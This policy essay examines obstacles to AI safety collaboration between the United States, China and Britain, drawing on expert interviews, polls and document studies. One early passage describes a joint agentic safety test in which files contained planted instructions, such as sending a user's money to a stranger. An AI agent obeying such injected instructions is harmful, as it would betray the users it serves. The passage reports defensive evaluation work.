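# Barriers to scientific collaboration on AI safety between the United States, China and the United Kingdom

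## Who works together on AI safety, and what can stand in the way

AI safety is research and practice aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, and Britain runs a state institute that tests them. Many researchers in the three countries say the dangers call for collaboration, and in November 2023 their governments signed a joint declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Yet projects involving all three countries remain rare. Experts have blamed politics, distrust, culture, language and a lack of technical people in talks. These explanations imply different outcomes, so they can be checked against cases.

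### What joint work looks like

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use takes in scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions run from plain unreliability to loss of control. (Systemic risks, such as the effects on jobs, mostly fall outside AI safety in the narrower sense.)

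The report is itself a collaboration, co-written with the involvement of more than 100 experts. Britain's AI Security Institute supplied part of the secretariat. The senior advisers included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, as well as academics from Berkeley and Princeton. The printed list of countries that nominated members of the advisory panel includes China and the United Kingdom but not the United States. American scientists took part although their government, going by that list, did not.

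*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test that public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran together. They tested agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked innocent, but a file that the agent had to open contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other models and human annotators then judged whether the agent had behaved safely. Singapore's institute led this strand, on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain's led another on cyberattacks. The participants translated the fraud and leakage tasks into eight languages, including Mandarin. No Chinese or American body took part, although the United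 States belongs to the network that organised the exercise.

A shared standard for reporting AI incidents is still mostly an idea. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles. It argues that a shared definition of an "AI incident" would let countries combine their records. Any such standard would have to specify who receives which information and how serious an incident must be to require a report. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear at the time which incidents would qualify.

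Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish coordination, in which ministers sign a statement of common aims and then pursue them separately, from collaboration, as when the American and British institutes test a model together. Scientific collaboration in this sense means joint papers, shared tests and data, research visits, conferences and expert dialogues, but not treaties between governments.

### Why rivals might want it

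Countries have reason to work together on AI safety because AI spreads across borders. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. American companies have begun to use them, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), so a weakness in a Chinese model can end up in an American product. A criminal could just as easily get an American model to write code for an attack on a Chinese hospital. R. David Edelman, a former US official, said in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Brookings think tank, that both countries worry about non-state groups using AI for hacking or biological weapons. Both also worry that AI could help cause a conflict that neither intended.

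None of this requires goodwill. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recall, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Former US officials make a blunter argument for talks on AI safety, which Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*: Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. (Knowledge that helps a rival is also the main argument against cooperating.)

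The three countries would bring different things to a joint project. Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the trained model to itself and sells access. ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China. A safety researcher in Shanghai therefore has trouble studying the strongest American systems, while one in London can download a Chinese model and examine how it works. Britain's main contribution is testing. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.) The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with £100 million in funding over two years, and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a recent report, the London think tank Chatham House calls the funding a significant investment but less than a major private lab spends in a week.

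Researchers in the United States and China already write more AI papers together than those of any other two countries, Bucknall and colleagues report. On AI safety in particular, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it still held that place in 2022, the last year with complete data. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The question is why there is so little collaboration on safety, and why it so seldom involves the newest models or the state institutes.

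### Channels and rules

Diplomats number dialogues by how official they are. In a Track 1 dialogue, governments talk to governments, as American and Chinese officials did about AI in Geneva in May 2024. A Track 2 dialogue brings together experts who do not represent their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security for seven years. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, some serving officials join the experts. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) took a group from the Pentagon and the State Department to two such meetings in Beijing in 2013. Edelman told Brookings that Track 2 is attractive because participants can explore ideas while governments remain free to deny any part in them.

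An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models or studies their risks. The American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024, according to *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses the center. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute (AISI), lists the network's ten members, which include the United States and Britain but not China.

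Export controls are legal limits on selling or sending technology to named countries or organisations. The United States uses them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. A sanctions list names people and organisations with which a government restricts dealings. The US Treasury's main list bars Americans from almost any dealing with those on it, while the Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts exports. The Commerce Department added the Chinese company Huawei to the Entity List in 2019. Academics may have to check a foreign colleague and the colleague's university against such lists before they start work.

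### Five possible barriers

Suppose a researcher in Beijing and another in London want to run the same test on Chinese and Western models, to see how well each can break into a computer network. Experts, including 24 in China and Britain interviewed for a 2024 study, repeatedly describe five obstacles to such projects. Laws are not among the five, though a law may be what finally stops the researchers. A government can write a rule because it distrusts the other side, and it can also change the rule without warning, so each case requires asking whether the distrust or the sudden change stopped the project.

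A joint test may need a year or two of funding, visas and permissions, so unpredictable politics could stop it if either government changes its mind halfway. Perhaps more often, the project never starts because a careful researcher (or the researcher's dean) sees the risk and picks a less risky topic. If unpredictability is the barrier, projects should halt soon after an election, a diplomatic quarrel or a new order, and resume when relations improve, while the science and the people stay the same. A ban that has stood for ten years also blocks work, but it reflects steady hostility rather than unpredictable politics.

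Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Before the study came out, President Trump rescinded one of the most important of these, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Yet they describe a good deal of continuity between recent US administrations, notably on chip controls and on a limited willingness to talk to Beijing.

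Suppose the London researcher would gain *G* from sharing a set of hacking tasks, would lose *L* if the partner misused them, and puts the chance of misuse at *q*. Sharing makes sense when *G* is greater than *q* × *L*. Distrust raises *q*, but that matters little when *L* is small, which is how enemies could share permissive action links. So if distrust is the main obstacle, joint work should survive on harmless subjects, fail on sensitive ones, and recover where each partner can check what the other does. If harmless projects fail too, something other than distrust is probably the cause.

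Secrecy alone is weak evidence of distrust, because friendly institutes also withhold information. Canada's institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, wants evaluators to be as open as possible but to withhold sensitive data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological hazards. Even scientists who trust each other may need permission from officials who distrust the other country. ABC News reported that Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and that Beijing accuses Washington of wanting a monopoly. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has lasted seven years without trust between the governments, on the basis of what Edelman calls mutual interest. That is encouraging, but the participants mostly exchange ideas, so *L* is low. Sharing hacking tasks would be a harder test of whether mutual interest is enough.

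Cultural differences could end the project before secrecy becomes a concern. If one researcher regards a threat to social stability as a safety problem and the other does not, they may never agree on what the test should count as a failure. They may also have different habits, such as whether they criticise a colleague's result in public. Culture would be the likely cause if disagreements persisted between people who read each other's language well and had nothing to hide.

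The evidence is mixed on whether the United States and China fear the same risks from AI. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) describes China's approach as more explicitly about sovereignty, social stability and national security. But Siddiqui and colleagues, who read the two countries' official documents in the original languages, found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Their finding warrants caution because they collected the documents in April 2024, had about twice as many from China as from the United States, and used no formal measure of agreement between the people who sorted the passages. Official documents also provide little evidence of how well individual scientists work together in a laboratory.

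Language can prevent collaboration before researchers make contact. A researcher who reads only English will not find a good paper in Chinese, cite it or write to its author. When this happens on a large scale, it creates a language bubble, a group of experts who mainly read and cite work in their own language and so miss what others know. Ambiguous words can also cause misunderstandings. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so an English-speaking official may take a modest proposal about safety to be about national security. Citations are the obvious evidence for language bubbles, provided that the papers compared are similar in quality and subject. Papers that gained foreign readers after they were translated would be better evidence.

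Some differences in wording have nothing to do with translation. According to Berkowitz, the White House said in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), an English dispatch on the agreement from China's state news agency, Xinhua, uses "AI" throughout. Political barriers leave evidence such as cancelled visits and refused grants, while a paper that nobody abroad read leaves none, so a list of cancelled projects will tend to overstate the importance of politics.

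Collaboration can be held back when technical experts, the people who build, test or study AI systems, are missing from the meetings where projects could be set up. Officials can agree that AI incidents matter, but someone who tests models has to work out which events count, what to record and whether the other side could reproduce the finding. Without such people, the talks may produce only a general statement, and researchers on the two sides may never get a budget or even an introduction. Edelman told Brookings that "intergovernmental" generally means companies and civil society are not invited, although private companies invented the technology with a lot of help from universities.

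If the absence of technical experts is a real barrier, talks that include them should lead to more specific plans, and more of those plans should be carried out. The comparison needs care, because talks also fail for reasons that technical experts might not be able to fix. Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague in the dialogue, calls the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks with China "shambolic", and blames poor diplomatic preparation that left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda.

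## What 24 experts in China and Britain said in 2024

All five barriers appear in one small set of interviews. In *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks*, Xu and Castro (2024) examined whether AI experts outside government in the two countries had the same worries, and how their attempts at collaboration had gone. Their main subject was open source AI, a loose term that includes open-weight models. Barriers to collaboration take up only about two of the study's ten pages, so it offers limited evidence on them.

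### How the interviews worked

From March to June 2024, Xu and Castro spoke to 19 experts in China and five in the United Kingdom, who worked at universities, research institutes, technology companies and consultancies. They chose people for their knowledge of AI technology and policy, a method called purposive sampling. Researchers use it to find "information-rich cases", according to the review *Using Qualitative Methods to Understand the Interconnections Between Cities and Health*. They seldom expect the sample to represent a population.

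The researchers say they interviewed few people in Britain because Western media already cover British views widely. That is a fair reason to spend more time on interviews in China, but the small British sample makes the two countries hard to compare. If one British expert had answered differently, the British result would have moved by 20 percentage points.

The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer had a list of topics but could follow up on what participants said. Participants chose between one recorded interview and several short unrecorded conversations, during which the interviewers took notes by hand. Both options took about an hour in total. The unrecorded option probably helped cautious people to speak, but some of the evidence therefore exists only as handwritten notes, and the study doesn't report how much.

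Xu and Castro then coded the transcripts and notes in the usual way. They read the material several times, attached short labels to the relevant passages, and wrote a codebook that defined each label and gave examples. They discussed any passage they disagreed about until they agreed, then grouped the labels into themes. They don't report how often they disagreed, which would have helped readers judge how clear-cut the categories were.

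The published quotations overrepresent Britain. Six of the twelve come from British experts, although 19 of the 24 interviewees were in China. Each quotation is labelled with a number and a country code, and together they come from ten people. Four of the five British experts are quoted, one of them three times, and six of the 19 experts in China are quoted once each.

### What worried them

Xu and Castro counted only each person's first answer to the question "What worries you most about AI safety?" Seventeen people named safety risks, four named societal risks and three named existential risks. The study uses "safety risks" narrowly, to mean systems that are inaccurate, unreliable or dangerous to the people using them, as when a self-driving car crashes. It classes deliberate misuse, such as fraud with deepfakes, as a societal risk, and irreversible global catastrophes as existential risks.

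An expert who feared that AI systems might not have human goals and values correctly encoded was counted in the safety group, though many people would call that a worry about loss of control. The count therefore doesn't show that only three of the 24 experts took loss of control seriously. Xu and Castro warn that a low count for a risk does not show indifference to it.

The British experts talked more about children's use of AI and about unemployment, while some of the Chinese experts talked about existential threats and AI weapons. But only four people named a societal risk as their top worry and three named an existential one, so the contrast may reflect the views of a few individuals.

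The two groups agreed almost completely on open source AI. All 24 experts thought open models had significant benefits, and the risk they raised most consistently was malicious use. A British and a Chinese interviewee made nearly the same remark about this risk. The Chinese interviewee said that for a skilled attacker, "whether the model is open or closed does not matter". Experts in each country also found their own government's approach to regulation reasonable.

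If people with such similar worries rarely work together, a basic disagreement about what is dangerous is unlikely to be the main reason, though they agree only in fairly general terms.

### What they blamed

Xu and Castro sorted the obstacles to international collaboration into three counted categories. Language appears only in their discussion.

| Barrier | People (of 24) | What the category covers |
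|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical uncertainties | 20 | Distrust, hostility, unpredictable relations, export controls |
| Limited expert involvement | 2 | International talks with too few technical people |
| Cultural differences | 2 | Values, beliefs, social norms and ways of communicating |
| Language | Not counted | Groups of experts who do not share what they know |

The big category mixes several complaints. One British expert said that negotiating is hard when "your partner is saying one thing and doing something completely different". A Chinese expert spoke of "mutual antagonism and hostility". Another British expert pointed to export controls and the chip industry, and feared something like a third world war. Although the word "uncertainties" suggests sudden changes in relations, none of the three described a project that had to stop because of one. A fourth interviewee, from Britain, came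 closest, and thought the months before the 2024 American election were a "breathing period" with room for dialogue.

So the 20 experts blamed politics in a broad sense, and we can't tell how many meant distrust and how many meant unpredictability. The experts may not have separated the two either, since a government that reverses its policy every four years is hard to trust. But the remedies differ, because inspections can ease distrust, while sudden policy changes call for a long-term guarantee.

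Xu and Castro found that distrust makes scholars less willing to communicate at all. If so, distrust can end a collaboration that no official has forbidden.

The culture category is also muddled. Xu and Castro begin with values and communication styles, but their AI safety examples are differently trained AI models, domestic regulations and varying interests. The last two are legal and political matters. Xu and Castro don't quote either of the two people who blamed culture, so it is unclear what those people had experienced.

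The paper has one sentence on language barriers, which reports that experts noted they can create a "bubble" between groups and prevent them from sharing knowledge. It gives no example of a paper that someone missed because of a language barrier. It recommends that experts publish AI safety news promptly and in several languages.

### Why technical experts stay away

Only two of the 24 experts cited limited expert involvement as a barrier. Some interviewees who develop AI told Xu and Castro that international dialogues include too few other technical people. They don't expect such talks to produce practical solutions, which discourages them from taking part in future.

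Together, these remarks describe a loop. Meetings with few technical people end with general statements, so engineers who attended or heard about them from colleagues decline the next invitation. The next meeting then has even fewer people who could turn principles into practical work, and its result is likely to be just as vague.

The interviewees regretted the absence of other technical people, so each researcher's choice to attend depends on what the rest do. Suppose ten researchers would each attend if at least three of the others did. If organisers invite them one at a time, all ten will refuse, because each will see no colleagues on the list. If the organisers instead approach four together and tell each that the other three are willing, all four can accept, and the remaining six then have a reason to follow. This doesn't require anyone to change their opinion of international talks.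 If the loop works like this, filling several seats at once would be an easy way to break it.

The interviews are much better evidence for why researchers turned down invitations than for the other half of the loop, that the talks failed because those researchers were absent. Researchers know their own reasons for declining, but they are less able to judge why talks they didn't attend failed.

Experts may also be absent from official talks because governments choose who attends, not only because they are discouraged. When China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described a dialogue on AI with Britain in May 2025, it named only government departments and their officials. At the official US-China meeting in Geneva in May 2024, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. An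 American engineer frustrated by the Geneva meeting would fit the loop, but Beijing's choice of delegates would have caused the frustration.

Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published an account of unofficial US-China dialogues on subjects that include loss of control and cyber threats. Scientists and researchers have kept taking part for several years, which suggests that the loop can be interrupted.

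One of the interviewers had a public position on all this. Xu and Sun (2024), in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, argued in June 2024, the last month of the interviews, that most participants in Track 2 dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals. They gave no figures. They thought scientists would move the talks towards technical problems and make them less political, and they suggested joint research on algorithmic bias and deepfakes. (Those are mild subjects, on which neither country would have to reveal much.)

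An interviewer who already holds this view may ask leading questions or listen more closely to people who agree, but Xu may have got the idea from the interviewees. The counts are mildly reassuring, because coding that favoured the argument for inviting more scientists would probably have put more than two people in that category.

### A third country or the United Nations

The two groups disagreed most sharply about who should lead. Several British experts told Xu and Castro that a third country outside the US-China rivalry, such as the United Kingdom, should do so. All the Chinese experts preferred the United Nations or another global institution that excludes no country. They tended to see Britain as another Western country on the American side rather than a suitable "middleman".

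The British experts seem to want a leader from outside the dispute, while the Chinese experts seem to require that every country be allowed to take part. One Chinese expert said that Washington appeared to want agreement among its allies first, and objected to countries that "form exclusive small circles". Britain could meet the Chinese requirement for a single meeting by inviting every country, but it would still control the guest list. The UN meets the requirement automatically, but with nearly 200 members it would find it hard to work out the details of a hacking test.

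It is hard to say how much weight the Chinese experts' unanimity deserves, because their view matches government policy. After the Geneva talks, Gu (2024) wrote in *U.S. and China Should Have a Open-Minded AI Discussion* that China wanted to expand the UN's role in governing AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes how Beijing has used the UN framework to present itself as a leader in helping developing countries build AI capacity, including through a UN resolution in July 2024.

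The Chinese interviewees may sincerely agree with their government, since people naturally prefer a forum that can't exclude them. They may also have been careful because they were talking to foreigners about a matter on which Beijing has a position. Anonymity would have made it safer for them to dissent, but they would hardly have benefited from doing so. The British experts' views are open to the same suspicion, since several recommended a role that would flatter their own country.

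### How far to trust the counts

The three barrier counts add up to 24, the number of people interviewed. Xu and Castro do not say how they counted answers to this question, but the total suggests that they counted each person once, under the obstacle that person named first or stressed most. The match could also be a coincidence, if some people named two barriers and others named none. If each person was counted once, the count of 2 for cultural differences does not mean that the other 22 thought culture was harmless. Experts also brought up language, though none were counted under it.

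Xu and Castro don't split the 20 experts who blamed geopolitics by country, but if each person counts once, the totals give a rough split. Only five of the experts were in Britain, so at least 15 of the 19 in China must have blamed geopolitics. Xu and Castro also write that most experts from both nations considered it the most significant factor, so at least three of the 20 were in Britain and at most 17 were in China. The share blaming geopolitics would then be between 79% and 89% in China and between 60% and 100% in Britain.

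Now suppose that Xu and Castro had drawn their 24 names at random from a complete list of AI experts in the two countries. Chance alone would still make the result imprecise. Wilson's formula, which copes better with small samples than the simplest textbook method, gives a 95% confidence interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96. For 20 people out of 24 the middle of the interval is 0.787 and the margin is 0.146, so the true share could be anywhere from roughly 64% to 93%. For two out of 24 the interval runs from about 2% to 26%.

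These intervals don't overlap, so even a sample this small would be enough to rank geopolitics first if it were random. The absence of technical experts could still be the main complaint of one expert in four, so the other barriers would not necessarily be minor. The 19 Chinese experts all gave the same answer about the UN, but even if they had been a random sample, about one in six Chinese experts could disagree with it.

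But the sample wasn't random, and no formula can correct for that. *Sample size determination*, a guide for health researchers, warns against statistical inference to a wider population from convenience samples, which are made up of whoever is easiest to reach. A hand-picked sample has the same problem. People who agree to spend an hour talking to a foreign think tank about collaboration are probably keener on it than their colleagues. Someone who has been warned off foreign contacts, or who thinks the other country's scientists are spies, is more likely to say no. The interviews may therefore overstate how many experts want closer ties and miss the people who face the highest barriers.

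Counting is also difficult because people in semi-structured interviews talk about what they know and care about, as *Motivating participation in open science by examining researcher incentives*, another interview study, points out. One interview is therefore not always comparable with another. That study still reported proportions because they are informative, and Xu and Castro's counts are useful for the same reason. It would also have been useful to know how many of the 24 interviewees build AI systems themselves. If only six did, and the two who complained about missing engineers were among them, then a third of the people best placed to make that complaint made it.

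The largest gap is that Xu and Castro interviewed nobody in the United States, although the experts mostly blamed relations between the United States and China. Nineteen of them were in China and five were in Britain, an American ally. An American scientist might have named the same barrier for a different reason, such as fear of breaking American law. The interviews also took place before Donald Trump returned to office and before the US-China agreements on AI of September 2026. The political complaints may therefore be out of date, though there is less reason to think the remarks about language are.

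### Who published the study

The British Embassy in Beijing gave the study financial support, but Xu and Castro state that their centre kept complete editorial independence. This is easier to believe because the study reports that every expert interviewed in China preferred the UN to Britain as a leader, a finding the embassy is unlikely to have wanted.

The publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, describes itself in *About the Center* as part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank based in Washington. ITIF supports policies that speed up innovation, opposes those that inhibit it, and believes businesses should usually compete with relatively few restrictions. ITIF's *Our Supporters*, a recent list of donors, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but doesn't show who was donating in 2024.

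These views matter most for the study's findings on open source AI. In March 2024, the month the interviews began, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (Castro, 2024) urged the US government not to restrict open models. The study reports that the experts unanimously agreed that open models bring significant benefits, and it concludes that open source is an especially good basis for British-Chinese cooperation. The experts may well have seen those benefits, but the study does not include the list of questions, so readers can't check whether the wording encouraged that answer.

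The low count for existential risk also matches the publisher's views. The Center for Data Innovation opposes slowing AI development, and in September 2026 it wrote that claims of an imminent existential threat from AI "lack a clear empirical basis". The barrier counts have no such obvious connection to its policies, which is a reason to trust them a little more than the rest.

In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) later proposed that the United States and China track AI incidents together and run joint exercises in which researchers try to make models misbehave. "None of this work requires trust or political alignment", he wrote. This is in tension with his own interviews, in which distrust made scholars reluctant even to talk. He could reply that the experts described how people behave now, while he described what the work strictly needs, but someone would still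 have to persuade the reluctant scholars to start.

His colleagues want much tighter limits on what China can learn from American research. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026) counts AI among the industries that decide national power. It proposes that American universities disclose every research partnership with China in real time, and that the two governments' science agreement cover only subjects that give China no help in those industries. The agreement could include research on endangered species but not on electric vehicles. Joint work on AI safety would be hard to classify, because a method that makes a model more reliable usually makes it a better product as well.

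## How other studies of expert opinion compare

Xu and Castro interviewed no Americans, so their 24 experts can't tell us whether people in Washington see the same obstacles. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, published a small poll that helps answer that question in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met. Other recent studies of AI researchers' views focus on different subjects, such as how severe various risks are, and mention collaboration between countries only briefly.

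### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel polled 13 people. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six took part in Track 2 dialogues or worked on AI safety. All 13 rated twelve possible topics for official US-China talks on AI safety, some taken from the document study by Siddiqui and colleagues. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that the governments could make meaningful progress, and on its value in reducing serious risks.

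In Kimmel's study, both the former officials and the Track 2 and safety group thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open source software. The Track 2 and safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, nuclear risk again scored well, as did AI-enabled weapons such as biological ones, biosecurity controls on models, and dangers from non-state groups.

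Earlier breakdowns in cooperation between the United States and China help explain the officials' pessimism. China suspended climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking with the intent of helping their own companies, but, as Kimmel points out, neither trusted the other to judge "intent".

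These cases help separate two complaints that Xu and Castro counted together. Unpredictable politics stopped the climate talks, which ended over a quarrel unrelated to the climate. The hacking agreement failed because the parties didn't trust each other and had no way to check compliance, and it would probably have been weak even in a politically calm year. The poll doesn't show which kind of failure the seven officials had in mind when they gave their scores.

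The 50% line also deserves limited weight. Kimmel doesn't explain how ratings from 1 to 5 became percentages. If 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, one official raising a score by one point would have lifted the group's average by about 3.6 percentage points, which could easily have moved a topic from just below the line to above it.

The gap between the two groups is more informative, because they answered the same questions about the same topics. It probably has a lot to do with who took part. Kimmel found the officials among professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals. A diplomat's former colleagues have attended many of the same failed meetings, while people who choose to take part in Track 2 dialogues are unlikely to think them hopeless.

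Government experience does not always make people pessimistic, though. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall ran AI strategy at a Pentagon centre. *Ahead of Beijing*, which they wrote with Elmgren after talks in China in spring 2026, describes the three's continuing work towards "common cause" on loss of control. They would fit either of the poll's two groups.

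The poll is also about governments, so the low scores are only indirect evidence about scientific collaboration. Two laboratories could still work together on a topic where two delegations had no hope of progress. The two governments had already announced a dialogue on AI safety in May 2026, but that doesn't refute the former officials, who were rating the chance of progress once talks began.

The diplomat and the engineers in the 2024 interviews agree about technical experts. Kimmel observes that much of the important knowledge is outside policy circles, in companies, universities and safety organisations, and proposes that governments ask people there for written comments before the talks. The US government had already invited comments on a new US-China trade board. One suggested question is which safety efforts would work less well without the other country's government. Asking for written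 comments would be cheap and would not require an engineer to join a delegation, but it can't replace the conversation in which two researchers discover that they could run a test together.

### How AI researchers see one another

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI systems would take over AI research, and whether this could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last. They did not ask about obstacles to working with researchers in other countries, but they showed some participants a simple proposal for an international treaty against AI systems that copy or improve themselves, and asked what could go wrong with it.

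Field and colleagues discuss national attitudes in one short paragraph of the published study, which they call speculative. Participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion. The only one quoted, a professor at a Chinese university, said that people on the social network Weibo don't think it possible, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Participants from Germany and Britain described similar doubts, which one PhD student contrasted with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

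If that is right, British and Chinese researchers are on the same side of a divide between Silicon Valley and almost everyone else. This would fit the 2024 interviews, in which Chinese and British experts had much the same worries. The divide would also be an obstacle to collaboration that has little to do with governments. A Californian who wants to study runaway self-improvement might struggle to interest colleagues in either Beijing or London.

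However, the researchers also differed by employer. Everyone interviewed from the leading AI companies discussed automated research regularly at work, while the academics often had not thought much about it. One company researcher said that in a university "you can't talk about this" without risking your funding. Field and colleagues counted only five companies as leading ones, all of them American-owned. Comparing a Chinese professor's report with the mood at OpenAI therefore mixes up differences between countries with differences between employers. It would be fairer to compare professors in different countries, or staff at OpenAI with staff at a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, but 25 interviews are too few for that.

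This evidence about what Chinese people think also comes from a professor who seems not to share their doubts. Elsewhere in the study, the professor predicts that companies will try to remove humans from research "by all means".

A Chinese expert made a similar point at a meeting in Tokyo, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. The expert said there was some Chinese interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, but that the idea was not driving Communist Party policy or the investments of entrepreneurs and local governments. People who are not interested in AGI may still care about safety. Someone who builds a medical chatbot, for example, has good reason to worry about its reliability without believing in an intelligence explosion.

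Attitudes may also have changed since 2025. *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of conversations there in July 2026 from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, cites a database of Chinese AI safety papers. The database grew by a couple of papers a month in 2023 and by 50 to 60 a month in mid-2026. Many of the papers closely resemble Western work, including studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves. More papers don't prove that the average researcher is more worried, but an American looking for a Chinese colleague with similar interests now has many more people to choose from.

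The way Field and colleagues recruited participants may have skewed their results. They invited 182 people, and only 25 accepted. Twenty of those 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. If half of the people invited held that view, and they were four times as likely as the others to accept, the interviews would have produced the same result. Ten participants came through professional contacts or earlier participants' recommendations, though the interviewers did ask for the names of people who might disagree.

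They found the other 15 through papers and conference workshops, using English search terms such as "recursive self-improvement". A researcher who published only in Chinese would have been very unlikely to be invited.

### A large panel with few people from Asia

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The researchers ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. Anonymity makes it easier for junior researchers to contradict famous ones, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that come from reading a question differently.

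The panel included 91 people from North America, 76 from Europe, 17 from Asia, and 88 from elsewhere or an unknown region. Asia supplied about 6% of the panel, and China's share can't have been higher.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, and declared a consensus if 90% of the ratings lay within one point of the median. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the mix of regions may have varied from one risk to the next. But if Asian experts made up about 6% of the raters for every risk, the panel could have reached consensus on an answer even if all of them disagreed with it.

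The panel rated competition between AI developers or states, but not barriers to collaboration. It put competition among the most severe risks, with the same severity score as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (3.49 out of 5). The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. With practical and affordable precautions, the estimate fell to 7%.

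That is a reason to want cooperation, but it doesn't show that cooperation is possible, or even that the experts expected it to lower the number. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the precautions short, so one expert may have imagined a treaty with China and another a stricter American law.

Chinese experts might have answered this question differently. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reported that Beijing had dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Kimmel likewise thinks that China may regard proposals for a pause as a covert way to contain it. More evidence of danger doesn't necessarily reduce this distrust, because a Chinese official who suspects the motive behind a warning may be even more suspicious of a stronger one. A panel with at most 17 Chinese members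 can't show how many scientists share the suspicion.

### What Chinese experts say in public

Wasil and Durgin (2024) used an older method in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collecting public statements by prominent officials and experts in the United States and China. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. Some of the statements, from both countries, expressed fear of an intelligence explosion or of AI systems escaping human control. Computer scientists at Peking University, for instance, wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic".

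This is compatible with the professor's report of Chinese scepticism. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and they favoured senior people who advise governments. The professor was talking about companies and users of a social network. A search for worried leaders can find some even in a country where most people are relaxed, and Wasil and Durgin say they did not try to measure how common such views were.

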